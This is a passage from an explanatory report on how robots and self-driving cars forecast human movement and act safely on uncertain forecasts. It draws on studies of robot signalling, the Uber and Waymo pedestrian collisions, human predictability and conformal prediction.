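A robot can also announce its plans. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short online videos of Spot, the four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. With six possible answers, people were right about 14% of the time when Spot gave no signal, no better than guessing. That rose to about 44% when Spot used body language (leaning or gesturing with its arm), 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with written text. The text result is probably inflated because the videos showed Spot's display enlarged. Oddly, people guessed better with body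 language than with no signal but were less confident.

Signals of a robot's next move help only while people believe them. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) put cartoon-like eyes or arrows on the screen of an industrial robot arm to show which target it was about to move to. Eyes led people to look at the target earlier, but neither signal made them significantly faster at naming it, and many participants said they rarely used the signals. In two further studies, reported in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026), the researchers told people what the signals meant. In each study, 14 people saw eyes, 14 saw arrows and 14 saw neither. People who saw eyes first looked at the right target 761 ms sooner than those with no signal in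 one study and 560 ms sooner in the other. This time, reliable signals also helped people name the target faster.

Partway through, the signal pointed to the wrong target twice in a row. Over the next six movements, people who had seen eyes were no longer significantly faster than people who had seen nothing. Pupil Labs, which made the eye trackers, reports in *Can Robots Communicate Intention with a Simple Glance?* that they looked less at the screen and more at the moving arm. Trust fell sharply, then recovered as the signals became correct again, as did most of the speed advantage.

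This is a particular problem for robots that anticipate. When a robot's forecast of a person changes, so does its plan, and any signal it has already given becomes wrong. A robot that revises its plan several times a second may act on better information than one that follows a fixed route, but it is also harder for people to predict. That may be part of why people found the robot that ignored them predictable, and why people felt unsafe around the assembly robot that switched between avoiding and approaching them.

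### How long people spent with these robots

All of these trials were short. People in the Berlin studies of robot eyes watched 38 movements in about seven minutes, and those in the block-building trial spent about 17 minutes with a moving robot. Many were students, some taking part for course credit, and all followed a script. A worker who has spent six months beside the same robot might ignore its signals, or might have learned to read its movements without them.

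Rare failures are also hard to detect in short trials. The ten people in the connector trial lined up roughly 460 connectors with the two anticipating robots. If such a robot made a dangerous misreading once in every 1,000 connectors, a trial of that size would have about a 63% chance of including none. But a worker who fitted one connector every 30 seconds would face about one such misreading per eight-hour shift.

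## What have self-driving cars shown about anticipating people?

Self-driving cars constantly forecast how strangers will move, at speeds where a mistake can kill. They can forecast a visible pedestrian's movement over the next few seconds well enough to drive among people. Two collisions show how this forecasting can fail. In one, the software repeatedly discarded its record of a woman's movement. In the other, a child was hidden until just before the car reached her, so the software had no movement to forecast from.

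### From tracked positions to a plan

A self-driving car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the road many times a second. Software puts a box around each object, labels it with a type such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, and links the boxes over time into a track. A forecasting network then uses the recent tracks and a detailed map of lanes, crossings and signals to predict where each object will go. The map helps a lot because a car in a turning lane will almost certainly turn, and someone walking towards a crossing will probably use it.

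The network gives each road user several possible paths with weights, for the same reason that a forecast of people passing a pillar needs both a left and a right path. The planner then scores each candidate movement of the car against all of these futures:

$$\text{cost(plan)} = \sum_k w_k\, C(\text{plan}, \text{future}_k)$$

Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb, and the network predicts a 98% chance that she stays there and a 2% chance that she steps out. Continuing at full speed has no penalty if she stays and a penalty of 1,000 if she steps out, so its expected penalty is 20. Slowing down has a penalty of 5 either way, so the car should slow down, even though she will almost certainly stay. With these penalties, slowing down is better whenever the chance of her stepping out is above 0.5%. The car therefore has to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, which requires much better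 calibration than predicting the most likely future does.

### How good the forecasts are

In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard test built from recorded traffic, a model sees about one second of everyone's movement and predicts up to six paths for the next eight seconds, each with a confidence score. Motion Transformer, a network that won the dataset's 2022 challenge, was off by about 0.6 m on average along the path and about 1.2 m at the endpoint, counting only the closest of its six predictions for each measure. Both figures are averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

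Other researchers try to predict only whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Three researchers at York University in Toronto published a common test for this in 2021. A model sees about half a second of video and predicts whether the person will start to cross one to two seconds later. Their own model was right for 87% of pedestrians in one set of recordings, but for only 58% in a harder set limited to people who were crossing or seemed about to cross.

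With one second of warning, a car travelling at 30 mph can't quite stop in time. It covers 13.4 m in a second but needs 13.9 m to stop, assuming it takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. False alarms are also a problem. If a car passes 100 people at the kerb and one steps out, a model that is wrong about 13% of the others raises about 13 false alarms. That's tolerable if the car only eases off a little each time, but not if it brakes hard.

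### A forecast that kept starting again

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported the following year that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 m away, travelling at about 44 mph, and could have stopped within about 24 m by braking hard.

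The software labelled her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching several times. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. Each time the label changed, the forecaster discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not estimate her speed or direction, so it often treated her as standing still.

Even a straight-line forecast from one second of her recorded positions would have done better, because it would have put her in the car's path however the software classified her. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 5.6 m in four seconds, more than the width of a lane.

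About 1.2 seconds before the impact, Uber's software recognized that the woman was in the car's path. But because the system was prone to false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. The car would have covered about 24 m in those 1.2 seconds, so it had no time to spare even without the delay. It hit her at 39 mph. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB gave that as the probable cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) also lists Uber's oversight of its safety drivers and its safety culture among the issues in the case.

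### How much of the safety comes from anticipation

Today's driverless cars have a much better record. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of four US cities where Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs taxis without drivers. Counting only collisions that police would normally attend, the institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. The gap may partly reflect differences in which crashes police attend.

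A crash rate can't separate anticipation from quick reactions or from simply obeying the law. Waymo's simulations partly separate them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, distinguish conflict avoidance, such as keeping a safe distance and managing blocked views, from collision avoidance, the emergency braking or swerving that follows when a conflict arises anyway. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, they took reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software.

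According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), its software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable crashes in simulations without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let a car ahead turn left. Most of the benefit therefore came before an emergency developed. The evidence comes from Waymo itself and covers crashes from one city, but it fits with the arithmetic of stopping distances.

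### A child behind an SUV

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car, gives the most detailed account. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school. The girl got out of the fifth of five vehicles queueing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

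The other official account differs slightly. In *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) own investigation, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. In both accounts, a tall vehicle hid her.

Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents the difference as evidence of the car's safety benefit.

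### The driver in Waymo's comparison

The attentive driver is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It is never drunk, sleepy or distracted, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists. Waymo researchers built it. The part that sets when the driver responds comes from *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024), whose four authors all work at Waymo.

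Engström and colleagues address the problem that traffic has no equivalent of the light in a button-pressing test. A car ahead may slow gradually, so it isn't obvious when to start timing the driver behind it. They start timing when something surprises the driver, meaning it goes against their expectations. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) applies the same idea to road users generally, and proposes that a self-driving car could use a measure of surprise while driving.

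For each type of conflict, people mark the moment when surprising evidence first appears, $T_1$, and the moment when the need to respond is clear, $T_2$. The gap between them is the ramp-up time. The researchers then fit a straight line to the responses of real drivers who had their eyes on the road in crashes and near-crashes:

$$\text{response time} = a + b\,(T_2 - T_1)$$

With made-up values of 0.3 seconds for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, the response to a child who comes into full view over 0.3 seconds comes after 0.45 seconds, while the response to a car that slows gradually over two seconds comes after 1.3 seconds. This is more realistic than a fixed response time. Traditional tables give 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion, and in that time a car at 17 mph travels more than 11 m.

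Once the model driver responds, its braking increases to 8.3 m/s² over about 0.28 seconds. It can also swerve. Scanlon and colleagues took these limits from real drivers in emergencies. In 16 of the simulated conflicts in Chandler, the model driver avoided 10 crashes and Waymo's software avoided 12. That difference is small, though the software also had the lower risk of serious injury in all 16.

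The most important assumption is that the model driver has the same speed and position as the Waymo car before the surprise. Scanlon and colleagues chose this so that the comparison would isolate the emergency response. In Santa Monica, the model driver was therefore also travelling at 17 mph past the queue of cars when the girl appeared.

### What the 14 mph amounts to

Waymo's post gives neither the distance at which the girl appeared nor the model driver's response time, but a little physics gives a rough idea of both. Assume that both drivers start at 17 mph from the same point, brake in a straight line, and decelerate at a constant 8 m/s². Braking from speed $v_0$ to speed $v$ takes a distance of

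$$\frac{v_0^2 - v^2}{2 \times 8}$$

Under constant braking, a car needs 3.16 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph (7.60 to 2.68 m/s), as the Waymo car did, and 1.16 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph, as the model driver would have. The Waymo car therefore began braking 2.0 m earlier, or about 0.26 seconds earlier at 17 mph. If both instead increase their braking gradually, as the model driver does, the gap is about 0.25 seconds. This is close to Ace's advantage over elite table-tennis players, and both are advantages in reaction time.

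If the car took 0.2 seconds to respond, it would have travelled 1.52 m in that time, so the girl would have appeared about 4.7 m ahead, roughly 0.8 seconds before the impact. The model driver would have responded after about 0.46 seconds. The table shows what would have happened at lower speeds with the same distance and braking.

| Speed when the child appears | Response after 0.20 s | Response after 0.46 s |
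| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 mph | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops 0.5 m short | hits at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | stops 1.8 m short | stops 0.4 m short |

At 12 mph, even the slower driver stops in time, so slowing by 5 mph beforehand protects the child more than responding 0.26 seconds faster. With the faster response, the car could have stopped in time from about 16 mph, only 1 mph below its actual speed. These results depend on the assumed 0.2 seconds and on the child appearing at the same distance. A slower car would also have arrived later, and the girl, who was crossing from the car's left, had nearly cleared its path when it hit her near its right headlight.

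The comparison with a human driver is just as sensitive. A model driver that responds 0.1 seconds sooner hits at about 12 mph, and one that responds 0.1 seconds later hits at about 16 mph. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the benchmark stricter or more lenient by changing $a$, which is like choosing a quicker or slower group of drivers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) reached the same conclusion about such tests in general. Its estimate of how often a skilled driver could prevent a collision "strongly depends on the chosen human driver model".

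Assuming that the model driver was going at the Waymo car's speed could favour either the driver or the car. The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, and a driver going that fast with a response time of 0.46 seconds would have hit her before braking. But a driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school and slowed to 12 mph would not have hit her.

### Expecting someone who can't be seen

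Forecasting networks predict a person's movement from a track, the record of that person's recent positions. A child hidden behind an SUV has no track, so even a network that is accurate over eight seconds can't assign probabilities to her possible paths. Once she appears, the car's reaction depends on its sensors, computing and brakes. To anticipate her, the car has to predict from the place and time of day that somebody may come out of the gap, and adjust its speed before it detects anyone.

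Software can do this by placing an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of whatever blocks the view and driving at a speed that would let the car stop. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest hidden gap and $t_r$ the car's response time, the speed has to satisfy

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8} \le d$$

To be able to stop before a gap 4.7 m ahead, a car with a response time of 0.2 seconds must be travelling at no more than about 16 mph. A car that applied this limit strictly to every parked vehicle would drive very slowly through most cities, so it also needs to estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden. In Santa Monica there were strong signs of this. NHTSA's document mentions the school, the drop-off hour, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph along 30 m of queueing cars would have added about 1.6 seconds to the trip.

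The 14 mph figure can't show whether the car drove well, because the model driver copies the Waymo car's conflict avoidance. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the children nearby, which is a question about conflict avoidance.

The car's speed near the school is also in dispute. The impact was about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, and Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car had probably been over that limit moments earlier. That's plausible, but the car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give its speed at the boundary.

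Waymo has since released a model better suited to NHTSA's question. It developed ReD, short for Reference Driver, with Delft University of Technology. ReD continually updates its estimates of what other road users intend and chooses when to brake or swerve. Waymo (2026) says ReD can also show how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, which describes the model, reports that it closely matches earlier findings on how drivers respond, including results from two recent driving-simulator studies. Those findings concern emergencies, so they are weaker support for ReD's account of caution beforehand. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) notes that the 14 mph figure came from the older model. Waymo's announcement of ReD doesn't include a result for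 Santa Monica, where the useful result would be the speed at which ReD passes the queue.

Neither NTSB nor NHTSA has published a conclusion from its investigation. NTSB released a preliminary account on 3 March 2026 without a probable cause, and still listed its investigation as ongoing on 20 April. NHTSA asked Waymo what paths the car had predicted for nearby road users and how its cars detect children. The answers would help show whether the car had allowed for someone it couldn't see, but they are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. A November Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's January investigation but gives no outcome.

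That report is mainly about a different failure of caution. NHTSA is examining whether a software fix stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with their red lights flashing. Most of the known incidents happened after the fix was in place. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. A stopped school bus is perhaps the clearest sign that a hidden child may step out, and the law requires drivers to act on it whether or not they can see anyone. Some of the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on. In Austin, one did so while a student was crossing.

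## Can people stay unpredictable?

A car that slows down outside a school at drop-off time is using routine to predict children it hasn't seen yet. Routine makes individuals predictable too, and a machine that watches someone for long enough can learn much of what they usually do. People are bad at being unpredictable on purpose, even when money is at stake, though a sudden change of habit can make a program's predictions less accurate for a while.

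### What months of watching reveal

Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of phone records from 45,000 people. The phone company logged the nearest mast whenever someone used their phone, and each mast covered about 3 km² on average. The researchers estimated how often the best possible algorithm could correctly predict which mast a person would be near in the next hour. For a typical person, the limit was about 93%. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

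The ceiling comes from entropy, which measures how much new information each observation carries. Someone who chose at random among 64 places would generate 6 bits an hour. The typical phone user generated 0.8 bits, as if choosing among only 1.7 places. Fano's inequality converts an entropy $S$ and a number of places $N$ into the highest possible accuracy $\Pi$:

$$S = H(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

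Here $H(\Pi)$ is the uncertainty about whether the prediction will be right, and the other term is the uncertainty about where the person is when the prediction is wrong. With 0.8 bits and 64 places, $\Pi$ is 0.93. The estimate needed some extrapolation because a typical user's location was unknown for about 70% of the hours.

The simplest rule fell short of the ceiling. It predicted that people would be wherever they usually were at that hour of the week, and it was right about 70% of the time. It did best at night (about 90%) and worst around lunchtime and in the early evening, when people were on the move. Later work came closer to the ceiling. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. In that study, a model that used only how often people visited each place was about 80% accurate, and one that also used their current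 place exceeded 90%. Longer histories helped, but the gains levelled off.

Much of this accuracy comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used GPS traces from 604 people, mostly students in Copenhagen. At roughly the scale that Song and colleagues used, guessing that a person would not move was right 88% of the time, against an upper limit of 95.5%. When the researchers excluded the time people stayed put and predicted only where they would go next, the limit fell to 71%, and a simple model based on the current place was right 40% of the time.

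Even the 71% figure applies to places where people stop for at least 15 minutes. A worker may stand at the same bench all day, so a program could predict their location perfectly without knowing which bin they will reach for next.

Forecasting activities gets closer to what a robot needs. In *Anticipating daily human actions*, Wen, Zhang and Chew (2026) compared two approaches using recordings of people's joints. One recognised the current action and then forecast the next, using either conventional machine learning or a large language model. The other forecast the person's movement and then identified the action from it. Recognising the action first was more accurate and more robust. This makes sense, because forecasts of joint positions get much worse within a second, while the steps of a familiar task can follow a predictable order for minutes.

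### Centaur and the choice that breaks the pattern

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model built to predict people's decisions. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each record gives, as text, the instructions and then one person's choices in order. The researchers kept 10% of the participants out of training, then measured how much probability Centaur gave to each of those participants' choices, given the same person's earlier choices.

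The score was the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the models psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur predicted choices better than the other models, but its predictions were still often uncertain.

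Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models when the task changed. Its training data included games with two options and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. In a three-option game, Centaur typically gave the choices people made a probability of 66%. A psychological model fitted to the most similar two-option game gave them 38%, and guessing would give 33%.

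Critics question how much Centaur uses the task it is given. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested it on four of the tasks it predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were deleted or replaced with an order to always answer "J". On two of them, it won even when given only the person's earlier choices. It did best with the full text, so the task was contributing something. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also trace much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices.

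*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. This is a serious objection for psychologists, who want to know why people choose as they do. A robot needs only a correct forecast, so a shortcut would be fine if it worked when the robot most needed it.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model that repeats a person's last choice can predict well while missing every change. If a worker uses one bin for 19 picks and another for the twentieth, "same bin as last time" is right for almost every pick. But a robot arm that relies on this prediction to avoid the worker's hand will get no warning when the hand moves to the other bin.

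Namazova and colleagues also had Centaur play a two-option game, basing each choice on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. Halfway through, the better option became the worse one. People usually switch after several disappointing rounds, but in some runs Centaur never did. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur behaved much like people in three other simulations, including a game where people explore more when they have more choices left. When Namazova and colleagues tested that game, Centaur didn't show this pattern.

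### Matching pennies

These people weren't trying to hide their choices. The simplest game in which hiding pays is matching pennies. Two players each show a coin at the same time, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose a machine wants a match and a person wants to avoid one. If the person shows heads with probability $p$ and the machine with probability $q$, the machine wins with probability

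$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the person shows heads 60% of the time, a machine that always shows heads wins 60% of the rounds. Copying the person's 60–40 mix would win only 52%, because the machine would then show tails too often. If the person shows heads exactly half the time, the machine wins half the rounds whatever it does. Game theorists call choosing at random with set probabilities a mixed strategy, and an even mix is the only one the machine can't exploit here.

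The choices also have to be independent of each other. Someone who alternates heads and tails has a 50–50 split, but a machine that detects the pattern can predict every choice. In *The BIG Bell Test*, a physics project that needed unpredictable settings for its experiments, about 100,000 people typed zeros and ones into an online game. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) reports that a program tried to predict each digit and players scored better when it failed. Even so, 52.4% of the digits were zeros, and 64.1% of neighbouring digits differed.

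| Person's habit | Machine bets on the commoner side | Machine bets on the opposite of the last choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin | wins 50% | wins 50% |
| 60% heads, otherwise random | wins 60% | wins 48% |
| Strict alternation | wins 50% | wins 100% |
| Players in the physics game | wins 52% | wins 64% |

The last row pools everyone's digits, so a program that learned each player's own habits could probably do better.

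### How well simple programs exploit people

*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* recounts how critics faulted early studies of human randomness for using artificial tasks that gave people little reason to try. Rock-paper-scissors for money is a fairer test. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 52 students each played 300 rounds against a program. The program combined several small models that counted what the player had done after each recent sequence of moves. The models looked back different numbers of rounds, from one up to five or ten. Before each move, the program used whichever model had done best over the last five or ten rounds.

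It beat more than 95% of the students. Against one of them it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47. Across 11 students who played the ten-model version, its average lead was about 36 rounds out of 300. That's well beyond what luck would usually produce in a single match, where a random player would typically finish about 14 rounds ahead or behind.

A larger study found a smaller gap. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), 298 online players finished an average of 15.4 rounds behind a small learning program, again over 300 rounds. Individual results varied widely, and if they followed a bell curve, about three in ten players would have finished ahead of the program.

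Arai and colleagues think players protected themselves by suddenly changing the rule they were following, for example from "after a win, play the move that beats my last one" to "after a win, repeat". Their results improved sharply after such changes, because the program had learned a habit they had dropped. The 298 players analysed were also the more careful ones, because the researchers had removed hundreds of others for signs of inattention, including taking less than 600 ms per round. The hurried players had done noticeably worse.

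People may vary their play more against a human opponent. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) compared the moves nine players made against each other with those they made against a random number generator. A few of the sequences played against people were more complex than any played against the generator, but most weren't, and nine players are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Hiding a choice and hiding a movement

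Someone can make a truly random choice by tossing a coin, and a machine then can't predict it from their past choices. But their body can still reveal the choice. In Schultze-Kraft's duel, people did no better against the computer after the researchers told them about it and asked them to be unpredictable.

People can also mislead a forecaster on purpose. A feint starts like one movement and then turns into another, so it works best against a machine that acts on early signs. Suppose a player leans one way before every move, and 20% of the leans are feints. A robot that trusts the lean is right 80% of the time. If half the leans are feints, the lean doesn't help the robot predict the move, and if most are, the robot should predict the opposite direction. The player faces the same problem as in matching pennies, except that a feint also takes time and effort. People therefore have a reason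 to feint less than half the time, so the lean still helps the robot predict.

A robot that moves early in the wrong direction loses time. In the earlier example of a 500 ms reach, suppose the arm commits to a bin after 200 ms and the hand then swerves to another. If the software detects the change at 300 ms, an arm with 20 ms of latency and a 300 ms movement arrives at 620 ms at the earliest, 120 ms after the hand. A robot that waits for the real movement can't be fooled this way, which may be why a professional remarked that Sony's table-tennis robot allowed no mind games.

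Hardly any of the forecasting experiments measured how much deception worsens the forecasts. Gómez-Izquierdo and colleagues recorded some adversarial handovers but didn't score them separately, so the effect of deception alone is unknown.

Failures are easier to find in unfamiliar settings. The pedestrian network in Schöller and colleagues' study did far worse than a constant-velocity model at Hotel, which differed from the scenes it had trained on. Centaur also did poorly on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. When Namazova and colleagues had it play the test by itself, it kept using old rules after they had changed and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

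Unusual bodies are a bigger gap in the evidence. The standard Human3.6M test scores a model on a single actor, so it can't show how well the model predicts someone who limps, uses a wheelchair or has a tremor. KNOWN's pose estimates were worse on unfamiliar images, though that isn't a test of disability. A model may predict someone with a limp badly at first even if that person moves very regularly. Fitting the model to a few minutes of that person's movements might recover much of the accuracy, as fitting a model to one person did in the PR2 experiment. No amount of observation would help a model predict a coin toss.

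### When acting on a forecast changes it

Forecasts made from recordings assume that people will do what they would have done anyway. Once a robot acts, they may not. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built this into a car's planner. They learned from examples of driving what human drivers seem to want, such as keeping their speed and avoiding collisions. The car then chose its own actions $u_R$ by working out how the other driver would respond to each:

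$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

where $R_R$ is the car's reward and $u_H^*(u_R)$ is the driver's best response to the car. In a driving simulator, the car learned to move in front of a person to make them slow down. At a crossroads, it backed up slightly to encourage the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed either tactic. They came out of the calculation because the planner treated the driver's next move as something it could change.

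The method assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do and responds sensibly, but people don't always do this. Some of the people who shared a room with the small robot in Michigan ignored it and reached around it, and a planner that assumed they would yield would have been wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a forecast performative if using it changes the outcome it forecasts, and a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to people's behaviour once they are responding to it. Repeatedly retraining a model on fresh data will make it stable if people's behaviour shifts little enough when the forecast changes and the training score meets some mathematical conditions.

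Suppose a robot forecasts how far from the middle of a corridor a person will walk, and takes more of the corridor the further away it expects them to be. Without the robot's influence, the person walks 20 cm from the middle, and they move over by another half of whatever the robot forecasts:

$$\text{position} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{forecast}$$

The robot first forecasts that the person will walk 20 cm from the middle, and they walk at 30 cm. After retraining, it forecasts 30 cm and they walk at 35 cm. With further retraining, they walk at 37.5 cm and eventually at 40 cm, where the forecast is exactly right. By then the robot has doubled the person's distance from the middle, which the forecast's accuracy doesn't show. If the person moved over by 1.2 times the forecast instead of half of it, retraining would never settle, and the robot would push them towards the wall.

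Matching pennies is the extreme case, because the person wants the forecast to be wrong. No fixed guess is stable, since the person switches to tails if the machine settles on heads, and switches back if it follows them to tails.

### Who benefits from adapting

A program that tracks a changing person needs a rule for how much of the past to use. The table shows the effect of this choice for a simple program that predicts a worker will next use whichever of two bins they used more often in a recent stretch of picks. The middle column is for a worker who uses their favourite bin 60% of the time, and the last is for one who always uses one bin and then switches permanently to the other.

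| Picks remembered | Chance of naming the favourite | Picks before it follows a switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 68% | 3 |
| 25 | 85% | 13 |
| 101 | 98% | 51 |

A program with a short memory adapts quickly when a player's habits change, but it can treat chance patterns as habits. A longer memory lets it detect weaker habits but makes it slower to adapt when they change. Someone who can change habits every dozen rounds is therefore harder to predict for a program that needs 25 rounds to learn one. This was only a partial defence in rock-paper-scissors, where the programs still came out about 5 to 12 rounds ahead per 100.

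People are slow to exploit a predictable program. Arai and colleagues describe an experiment in which people typically needed tens of rounds to gain any advantage over programs with fixed patterns. A program can also protect itself by randomising, though it then gives up its chance to exploit the person. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) argue in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that randomising your own moves can be easy, while recognising that an opponent's moves aren't random can be arbitrarily hard. A person who chooses moves by flipping a coin gets the same protection as a program that randomises.

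Over hundreds of repeated choices, the machine seems to gain more from adapting than the person does. In a single meeting, such as between a car and a stranger at a kerb, the machine has no record of that person's behaviour, so it has to rely on what people generally do and on how quickly it can respond. Workers at a bench usually have no reason to hide their next move, but they still change what they do. When a box of bolts runs out and a worker reaches for the spare one, a program that has watched them use the old box for months may still predict, with high confidence, that they will reach for the old one.

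## How can a robot act safely on a forecast that may be wrong?

Workers rarely reach for the spare box of bolts, and most alarms about rare events can be false, as with the EEG detector. Suppose a worker makes 1,000 movements beside a robot arm in a shift, and 10 of them enter the arm's path. A detector correctly classifies 95% of the movements that enter the path and 95% of those that don't. On average it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones (5% of the other 990), so about 16% of its alarms are real.

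More evidence helps quickly if it is independent. The odds of danger start at 10 to 990, and each alarm multiplies them by 95/5, or 19. Two independent alarms would make the danger 78% likely, and three almost 99%. But successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so an error in one frame will usually recur in the next, and a second kind of sensor adds much more evidence than a second frame.

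### When a weak forecast is enough

Whether 16% is high enough depends on what the robot does in response. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $C_F$ the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of missing a real one. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$ and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, so the robot should act when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The table applies this rule to three responses, with invented costs.

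| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when the probability is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow the arm for a moment | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Stop the arm until someone restarts it | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Push the worker's hand away | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

An alarm that is 16% likely to be real easily justifies slowing down and also justifies stopping, but it doesn't justify the push, which could hurt a hand that was never in danger. If the push could do more harm than the collision it is meant to prevent, the alarm must be more than 50% likely to be real to justify pushing.

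Slowing down is also reversible. If the next frame shows the hand turning away, the arm can speed up again after losing half a second, but it cannot undo a push. The rule treats the decision as a single choice made now, so it undervalues waiting when an action is irreversible and there is still time to collect evidence.

A robot with a threshold as low as 0.1%, like the car passing a woman at the kerb, needs very well calibrated probabilities, and checking rates that low takes thousands of examples. Many engineers therefore program the robot to work out the space a person may occupy and stay out of it.

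### Drawing a region from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of that space from the forecaster's past errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to a robot moving among pedestrians. They run the forecaster on $k$ recordings that it did not train on, measure the distance between each forecast and where the person really went, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a chosen failure rate $\delta$, the radius of the region is

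$$C = R_{(p)}, \qquad p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where $R_{(p)}$ is the $p$-th smallest error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and a failure rate of 5%, $p$ is 95, so the radius is the fifth-largest error. The planner then keeps the robot at least that far from the forecast position, plus a safety margin.

This works with any forecaster, though a poor one needs a larger region. If a new encounter comes from the same source as the recordings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

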